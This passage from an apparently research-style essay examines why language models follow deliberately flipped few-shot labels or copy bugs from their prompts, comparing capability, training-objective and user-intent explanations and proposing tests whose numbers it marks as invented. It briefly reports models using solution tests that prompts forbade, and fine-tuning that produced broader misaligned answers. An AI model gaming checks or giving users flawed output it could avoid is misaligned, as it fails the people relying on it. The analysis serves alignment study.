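*Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that supports the same conclusion. A programmer wants to merge two sets of status flags, which requires the bitwise operator `|`, but has borrowed code that uses `+`. When GPT-4o adapted the borrowed code, it gave the wrong operator a probability of 100%. It chose correctly when the researchers replaced the `+` with a blank or with `-`, which is more obviously wrong. This is a single example, but the researchers also tested four models on 3,683 mismatches between reused code and its new setting, and the best model resolved only 52% of them.

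### When the intended answer is out of reach

Dinh and colleagues report a much larger drop in performance than the one found for Codex, but much of it may not be due to misalignment. Their models had to continue a program that already contained a bug, and Dinh and colleagues note that a correct continuation can be difficult or even impossible. In those cases the model can't give the intended answer, at least while it has to keep the existing code.

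A fairer comparison removes the faulty code instead of replacing it with correct code. Given only the problem description and the start of the function, the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model solved 9.3% of problems, compared with 3.1% when the faulty code was included. The model would therefore have scored higher by ignoring the faulty code. By this measure, it fell about 6 points short of what it could do, although its score was nearly 52 points lower than with correct code.

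*Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small GPT model, which scored about 0.15 lower when repairing a faulty program than when writing one from scratch. But the repair had to preserve most of the original program, which makes it a harder task.

Models can also reproduce bugs that are not in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code before known bugs in public Java projects and had them write the next line. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, probably because the models had memorized them from their training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models produced buggy versions even more often when only the buggy version had appeared in their training data.

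If a test uses well-known code, a model's memory of that code could contaminate the results, but memory cannot easily explain what Sun and colleagues found. Their agents wrote the same missing piece in both versions of a project, so anything they remembered about it should have affected both versions equally.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, gave six models a single example function, either with a vulnerability or with the patch applied. The vulnerable example increased reproduced vulnerabilities by 1.0% to 5.5%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

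A single function is much weaker evidence of what a project accepts than several similar pieces of code from it. The test may also have missed a small effect. The models reproduced an average of 47.8 vulnerabilities only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. The study calls this symmetrical, but the totals across six models are about 287 and 187. If the cases were independent, a split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance. They are probably not fully independent, since the models seem to have seen the same functions, but the result is still too uncertain to show that models resist copying.

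None of these studies tested whether the effect still grows with size in current models. Sun and colleagues compared different companies' products, which differ in much more than size.

### Three prompts for flipped labels

Flipped labels allow a more complete test than buggy code, because users could plausibly want either the true sentiment or the demonstrated label. A user who mixed up two spreadsheet columns wants the true sentiment, while a complaints desk wants the demonstrated label. A tester can describe each situation in the prompt and see whether the model's answers change.

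1. Measure zero-shot accuracy on reviews with an obvious opinion. A high score shows that the model can give the true label.
2. Measure accuracy with correctly labelled demonstrations, which supplies $a$ for the following-rate formula.
3. Flip the labels and run the same demonstrations, in the same orders, with no note.
4. Repeat with a note that the labels are a deliberate recoding, such as "Someone changed the meaning of these labels on purpose."
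5. Repeat with a note that they may contain mistakes, such as "Someone may have entered some of these labels incorrectly."
6. Convert the three scores into following rates and compare them.

The two notes should be about equally long and appear in the same place. Neither should state the new mapping or tell the model what to answer, because the aim is to see whether it can infer what the user wants from a fact about the labels. Kossen and colleagues' instructions don't suit this purpose, because they told the model what to do and none warned of mistakes. Each note should have several wordings, in case a model reacts to one particular word.

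The tester should also try both notes with correctly labeled demonstrations. A good model should keep giving the true labels under either note. If the recoding note makes the model reverse them, the model is reacting to the note without checking the demonstrations. If either note makes the model's answers erratic, the tester can't attribute a change in its answers when the labels are flipped to the user's wishes.

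Suppose a model scores 88% with no demonstrations and 90% with correct ones, on 400 reviews split evenly between the classes. All numbers here are invented. With $a = 0.90$, the rate at which the model follows wrong labels is $(0.90 - \text{accuracy})/0.80$.

| Flipped demonstrations with | Accuracy against true labels | Following rate |
|---|---|---|
| no note | 26% | 80% |
| a note about deliberate recoding | 14% | 95% |
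| a note about possible mistakes | 74% | 20% |

The standard error of each following rate is at most about 3 points, so the 75-point difference between the two notes is far too large to be due to chance. The model can distinguish the two situations when the prompt describes them, and its zero-shot score shows it can give the true label. The tester has now measured both abilities in the definition.

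When the prompt includes the note about mistakes, the model still follows the wrong labels on 20% of the questions. This is the clearest sign of misalignment, because the note gives the model good reason to think that the user wants the true labels. The note corresponds to the instruction to write correct code in the Codex prompts.

The 80% with no note is harder to judge. If the labels were an accident, the model seems to meet every part of the definition. The user wanted "positive", and the model answered "negative" although it could have answered "positive" and can tell the two kinds of user apart when a note describes them. But without a note, both users would send the same prompt, so no system could satisfy both. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether "capable of distinguishing" means capable in general or capable with the information in this prompt, which Chen and colleagues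 do not specify.

### Other patterns of following rates

Other models might respond differently. The table below gives invented following rates for four models, with model P repeating the example above. All four classify reviews equally well.

| Model | No note | Deliberate recoding | Possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| Q | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| R | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| S | 5% | 8% | 4% |

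Model Q follows the demonstrations regardless of the note, and its small differences could be chance. Its results give no evidence that it can distinguish the two users, so the definition does not yet apply. They don't prove that it lacks the ability either, because a model may understand a restriction and still use what it was supposed to ignore. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models hard programming tasks, with and without the tests for checking the solutions. The models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks without the tests and 37.2% to 54.7% with them, and the higher range includes prompts that forbade using the tests.

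An easy check is to ask model Q directly whether the person who wrote the prompt believes the labels are right. If it answers correctly under both notes, it has the information but does not apply it to the reviews. If it answers at random, light fine-tuning on other tasks with similar notes might reveal a latent ability, though it might also create the ability.

Model R uses the ordinary meaning of the labels unless the prompt mentions a recoding. Without such a note, it answers correctly for the user with the mixed-up spreadsheet and incorrectly for the complaints desk. For the complaints desk, A is "negative" and B is "positive", so the definition could count model R as misaligned there, just as it could count model P as misaligned for the other user. A low following rate therefore doesn't prove that a model serves its users better.

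Model S gives the true label under every note, even when the user wants the opposite label. Its good score under the note about mistakes is therefore not evidence that it understands what the user intends. Running it with foo and bar as labels would show whether it can learn a mapping from demonstrations at all.

The procedure works best for instruction-tuned models. A base model that follows flipped labels despite a note about mistakes may be predicting the most likely text, even if it could infer which answers the note's author wanted.

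## Deciding between ability, objective and misread intent

A base model that follows flipped labels despite a note about mistakes may be good at learning from its prompt. It may also be doing what its training rewarded, and it may be failing its user. Researchers have defended each description, mostly using different tests.

### Following wrong labels as an ability

The view that following wrong labels is an ability comes mainly from Wei and colleagues. To score far below chance, a model has to learn the demonstrated mapping and apply it against the labels' ordinary meaning. The researchers consider this ability more attractive than relying on semantic priors, because a model that has it can take on tasks that its pretraining data omitted or even contradicted.

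If they are right, models that follow flipped labels should also do well with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They should follow flipped labels more reliably with more demonstrations, and use the same internal components for them as for unusual but correct rules. Earlier sections gave some evidence for each of these predictions. For example, Gemma-2 uses some attention heads for both off-by-one sums and base-8 addition.

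The claim about size is weaker. McKenzie and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from Redefine and similar tasks, that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. In one of these tasks, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any typos, and larger models are more likely to correct them. Demonstrations improved the Redefine scores of Gopher, a DeepMind model family, at every size, but larger models still did worse over at least part of the size range.

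Both findings could be right. Redefine states a new meaning once, while the flipped-label prompts repeat the new mapping 32 times. If larger models have stronger priors but also gain more from each demonstration, as the Qwen3 measurements suggest, they could do worse than smaller ones with a single statement but follow a long list of examples more closely.

Whether a model applies a label mapping also depends on something other than its ability to learn one. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning unrelated labels but followed flipped labels less.

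### Copying as what training rewards

Chen and colleagues attribute Codex's flawed code to its objective. They argue that Codex is better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user. They therefore expect it to complete confused, insecure or biased code with more of the same, however well it can program, and to introduce some flaws even after fairly good prompts. McKenzie and colleagues also point to the objective. In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs, so a model that writes bugs after bugs may be imitating the data better.

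This explains why Codex wrote worse code after unrelated bugs, which the capability reading cannot, because such bugs contain no mapping to learn.

Researchers could use the objective to explain either label, though. If a model gives the true label after two flipped demonstrations, they could say it does so because most lists of reviews are labelled correctly. To predict which label the model will give, they need an independent estimate of what usually follows such a prompt in human text.

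Changing the training data would be a better test. Chen and colleagues suggest removing buggy code before training, or tagging the training code by quality and then giving the model the "high quality" tag when people use it. If the objective explains the copied bugs, both changes should reduce them. Neither would do much about flipped labels, because a filter can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate recoding using only the reviews and labels.

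### Learning the user's errors along with the task

The intent reading is closest to the view in *Overthinking the Truth* that a model following its context "learns too much". The model learns both what the user is trying to do and the pattern of the user's errors, much as a model trained in the ordinary way on mislabelled data reproduces the wrong labels. The worry is realistic because people often repeat the same mistake. The paper's example is an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong method name. A competent colleague finishing that program would use the right one.

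If the model is misreading the user's intent, it should do better when the prompt makes the user's wishes clearer. Some coding agents wrote more secure code after a general reminder, which is consistent with this prediction.

It is hard to decide who counts as the user. In flipped-label experiments, researchers wrote the prompts and swapped the labels on purpose. To call the labels errors, we have to imagine a different user, such as someone whose spreadsheet got mixed up, and the experiments contain no evidence about what that person would want.

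A model can also fail to infer what the user wanted in two ways. It may try to help but wrongly guess that the labels are a recoding, or it may never take the user's wishes into account. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, distinguish an agent that behaves as a person wants from one that intends to do what the person wants, which can still make mistakes. On their account, only the model that tried to help would count as intent aligned.

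Kenton and colleagues warn against simply asking a system what it is trying to do, because its answer may not be trustworthy. The notes proposed in the previous section avoid this problem because they only require comparing the model's answers with and without each note. If a note about mistakes changes the answers and a note about recoding does not, the model is at least using information about the user.

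### How all three can be true

The capability reading concerns what the model can do, the objective reading concerns why training produced a model that does it, and the intent reading concerns whether the user wanted that answer. All three apply when a large base model answers "negative" for a rave review after seeing 32 demonstrations with labels flipped by a spreadsheet mix-up. The model has learned the flipped mapping and given the most likely continuation, but the user wanted the correct label.

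Now suppose the same prompt comes from the complaints desk. The same model gives the same answer, and the capability and objective readings apply as before, but the answer is right for this user. Measuring the model alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the intent reading.

The readings conflict only when someone uses one to rule out another. Larger models in both the PaLM and Qwen3 families followed flipped labels more, which counts against the claim that copying is just a failure of understanding that will disappear in more able models. Even if following the labels shows ability, something may still have gone wrong, because a model can use a real ability to give an unwanted answer.

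### Where 32 flipped labels could come from

The two-class prompts in the main size comparison had 32 demonstrations. Suppose a careful person labelled them and made independent slips 5% of the time. The probability that all 32 labels are wrong is

$$0.05^{32} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-42}$$

or about 2 in $10^{42}$. Even someone who got 30% of the labels wrong would produce such a list only about twice in $10^{17}$ attempts. Some single cause must have reversed all the labels, either a deliberate recoding or a systematic mistake such as a swapped column.

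| Explanation | Probability of 32 flipped labels | Next label in the document | Label the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | about $2 \times 10^{-42}$ | true label, 95% of the time | true |
| Deliberate recoding | about 1 | flipped | flipped |
| Systematic mistake | about 1 | flipped | true |

A recoding and a systematic mistake give the same probability to every label in the prompt, so the demonstrations can't shift the odds between them. By Bayes' rule,

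$$\frac{p(\text{mistake} \mid D)}{p(\text{recoding} \mid D)} = \frac{p(\text{mistake})}{p(\text{recoding})}$$

and this stays true after a thousand demonstrations. They also lead to the same next label. A model trained to predict that label would have the same loss whether it believed in a mistake, believed in a recoding or made no distinction. The difference would matter for prediction only elsewhere in the text, for instance where the writer notices the swapped column and apologises.

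A useful assistant has to judge whether the wrong labels are a mistake or deliberate, because the user wants "positive" if they are a mistake and "negative" if they are deliberate. Let $m$ be the probability that the labels are a mistake, given everything in the prompt. Following the labels gives the wrong answer with probability $m$, and ignoring them does so with probability $1-m$. If both errors are equally bad, the assistant should follow the labels when $m$ is below one half and ignore them when it is above. The best next-token prediction is "negative" at any value of $m$.

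Nobody seems to know what $m$ is in practice, but the lack of an explanation is some evidence of a mistake, because people who redefine "positive" on purpose will often say so, and people who swapped two columns without noticing can't. Suppose recodings and mistakes are equally common, and 70% of people who recode explain it. Among the prompts with no explanation, there would be 30 recodings for every 100 mistakes, so $m$ would be about 77%.

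With fewer demonstrations, the wrong labels could plausibly be slips. All four film reviews from the first section would be mislabeled by chance about 6 times in a million. If one prompt in a million contains a systematic reversal of either kind, slips are the more likely explanation for the four reviews, and the true label is the better guess for both the next label and what the user wants. A fifth flipped label would make a reversal more likely than slips. A short prompt and a long one can therefore test different things, even if every label is wrong in both.

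### A few wrong labels, and bugs that nobody wants

If only two of the 32 labels are wrong, they could easily be accidental. At a 5% error rate, about 27% of such lists would contain exactly two errors. The next label in the document would probably be the true one, which is also the label the user wants, so prediction and helpfulness no longer conflict. If a model gives the wrong answer after this prompt, the cause is poor prediction rather than the objective, and the model may be too sensitive to noise.

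An exception is when the errors have a pattern. Suppose both mislabelled reviews are sarcastic and the labeller took them literally. The next sarcastic review in the document would probably get the wrong label too. A model that picked up the pattern would predict the text well but not give the user what they want, as in the case of the programmer who always uses the wrong method name.

Buggy code differs from both cases because almost nobody who asks for a function wants a faulty one. After three faulty functions, the next function in a file is more likely to be faulty than it would be in a clean file, so the likely continuation differs from what nearly every user wants. Apart from unusual requests, such as exercises for a debugging class, $m$ is close to 1.

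There are also many ways to write a bug but only one way to flip a binary label, so each particular bug may be less likely than correct code even if a bug of some kind is likely. Chen and colleagues sampled from Codex at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favours the most probable tokens. If a buggy token had a probability of 40% and the correct one 60%, the buggy one would appear only about 12% of the time at this temperature. Codex still wrote more bugs after buggy examples, so it probably ranked the buggy choice first fairly often.

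### Comparing them as outer alignment failures

When a model copies bugs from its prompt, the gap between the training objective and what people want affects nearly everyone who asks for code. When the labels are consistently flipped, the gap affects only the share of users, $m$, whose labels are a mistake. When the prompt contains only a few random errors, there is hardly any gap. Copied bugs are therefore a stronger example of the gap than flipped labels, which are ambiguous without any information about the user.

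Flipped labels are better evidence than buggy examples that the model could have given the wanted answer, since buggy examples may only have interfered with Codex's ability to write correct code. The strongest flipped-label example would be a model that gives the true labels when the demonstrations are correct, but keeps following flipped labels after a note that they may be mistaken. The note raises $m$ without changing the demonstrations.

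One could object that a swapped column is the user's mistake, not the developer's. Whether following the swapped labels is still a misspecification depends on what the model was for. Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. If a company releases a base model as a text predictor, there may be no such gap. A company that sells an assistant presumably intends it to cope with common user mistakes, but the next-token objective has no term for that.

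Developers train assistants further after pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain everything assistants do. A 2026 coding agent that copies a flaw from neighbouring code may be continuing the text, or it may have learned in later training to match a project's conventions. An instruction to follow the project's style did make the copying worse.

### Whether following the labels is what the user asked for

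The best objection to calling it a failure when a model follows flipped labels is that the user asked for this behaviour. People use few-shot prompts to show what they want when an instruction would be awkward to write. Someone who supplies 32 consistent examples has specified a rule clearly, and a model that applied the usual meaning of "positive" instead would frustrate them. If it did this with the complaints desk's labels, every answer would be wrong.

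The objection is a convincing defence of the answer "negative", at least when nothing suggests a mistake. But an assistant could also give the label and add that the examples seem to use "positive" for unfavourable reviews, or ask whether that was intended. A short question would serve the complaints desk and the person with the spreadsheet equally well.

Questions take time, so an assistant should not ask about everything. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a question cost $c$. If the reply always settles the matter, asking is the best choice when

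$$c < \min(m,\ 1-m)$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1. The expected loss is 0.3 from following the labels, 0.7 from ignoring them and 0.1 from asking. If one question covers a batch of 1,000 reviews with the same labels, the loss from asking falls to 0.0001 per review. Asking would then be worthwhile even if the assistant were 99% sure of a recoding. Asking makes less sense in an automated pipeline where nobody can answer, although the assistant could add a warning to its output if the software allows it.

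Lists of labelled reviews rarely stop for someone to question the labels, so the training objective leads a base model to give such an interruption a very low probability. This may be a better example of outer misalignment than the wrong label itself, because a brief warning would help users who mislabelled the examples by mistake and barely inconvenience those who did it on purpose.

Most flipped-label tests can't detect when a model would point out the conflict, because they compare the probabilities of two labels and take the larger. A model that would have written "Your labels look reversed" is still scored as answering "positive" or "negative". To study assistants, a tester should let them write freely and score separately how often they point out the conflict, ask about it, or answer without comment.

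### Imitated falsehoods and misleading examples

The worry about imitation is older than the flipped-label tests. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. The paper called these errors imitative falsehoods and argued that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem by itself. These errors can occur without a wrong example in the prompt, because the misconception comes from the training text. As with bugs in code, hardly anyone who asks the question wants the false answer.

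The Inverse Scaling Prize also included tasks where the examples were correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, the model sees ten bets, each correctly labeled by whether the person was right to take it, and then has to judge another. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The final question breaks this pattern. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the person was wrong to take it, but a model that judges by outcomes will say they were right.

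McKenzie and colleagues report that small models scored at chance and many larger ones scored below it. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. The largest PaLM model also improved strongly. The PaLM models had no instruction tuning, which suggests that size alone can be enough to reverse the decline. On seven of the eleven prize tasks, PaLM's performance eventually began to rise with size.

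Later reasoning models did better still. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the prize tasks. Most of the models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and on the repetitive algebra questions, however long they reasoned. All of them scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task that people often get wrong and on which earlier large models scored near zero. That result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the correct answer is always "Yes".

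These reversals are evidence against a general claim that models cannot infer the intended task from misleading examples, but they are much weaker evidence about flipped labels. In Hindsight Neglect, the ten examples fit both the intended rule and the misleading one, so a model that understands the question can choose the intended rule without contradicting anything in the prompt. In a prompt with thirty-two flipped labels, each label contradicts the ordinary mapping. A model that is better at inference would conclude that someone reversed the labels, but the right answer would still depend on why they did so.

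*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) attributes many of the failures to models solving an easier task that resembled the real one. Adding one worked example, whose answer could show the difference between the two tasks, made PaLM's downward trends level off or turn upwards on all the tasks. But no such example can distinguish a recoding from a swapped column, because both produce the same labels.

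Gema and colleagues report a case where longer reasoning did not help. Models predicted students' grades from their habits, using invented groups in which more study went with lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. When the examples and the test student came from the same group, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25. When the examples came from another group, the error was 1.2 to 1.5 and stayed flat as the reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens. The examples were all accurate, but they did not contain the relationship the models needed. Reasoning about flipped labels has a similar limit, since it can show that the labels conflict with the inputs but not why.

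### Flaws that spread beyond the task

A model given a wrongly labelled example might learn a mapping from inputs to labels, or it might infer that the writer is careless or malicious. That inference could also make its answers to unrelated questions worse. Research on fine-tuning has found a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw leads to broader bad behaviour.

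*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, after training on data that included insecure code, gave more misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding-related context. A general code template and a template for Flask, a Python web framework, tended to have the largest effects, while a note about a Python programmer had a more moderate effect. On average, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

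This is evidence that a model can connect flawed code with more than coding errors, and that context affects whether the connection appears in its behavior. But the researchers changed the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that wrong labels in a prompt would have the same effect.

A tester could check whether the errors spread by asking the model unrelated factual questions after reviews with flipped labels, and the same questions after correctly labelled ones. If the model has only learned to swap the labels, its answers should be equally accurate in both runs. If it has inferred that the writer is unreliable, its answers should be less accurate after the flipped labels. That result would favour the objective explanation, because it would suggest that the model was imitating a kind of document. Equal accuracy would not settle the question, because someone who swaps two columns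 by mistake may be reliable about everything else.

### What the observations support

In the table, "weakens" means that an observation counts against some claim in a reading, such as the claim that models begin to follow wrong labels as they get larger. The last three rows are possible results of the tests proposed here and in the previous section.

| Observation | Capability | Objective | Intent |
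|---|---|---|---|
| Large models score far below chance after flipped labels | supports | supports | untouched |
| Larger models learn foo and bar better | supports | untouched | untouched |
| Following does not rise steadily with size across model families | weakens | untouched | untouched |
| Flan-PaLM learns unrelated labels better than PaLM but follows flipped ones less | weakens | supports | untouched |
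| The heads used for off-by-one sums also serve base-8 addition | supports | untouched | untouched |
| Middle layers favour the true label | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Codex writes worse code after unrelated bugs | weakens | supports | supports |
| Coding agents write safer code after a reminder | untouched | untouched | supports |
| Later models solve Hindsight Neglect | untouched | untouched | weakens |
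| Possible: a note about mistakes restores the true labels | untouched | untouched | supports |
| Possible: neither note changes the answers | untouched | supports | weakens |
| Possible: unrelated answers get worse after flipped labels | untouched | supports | untouched |
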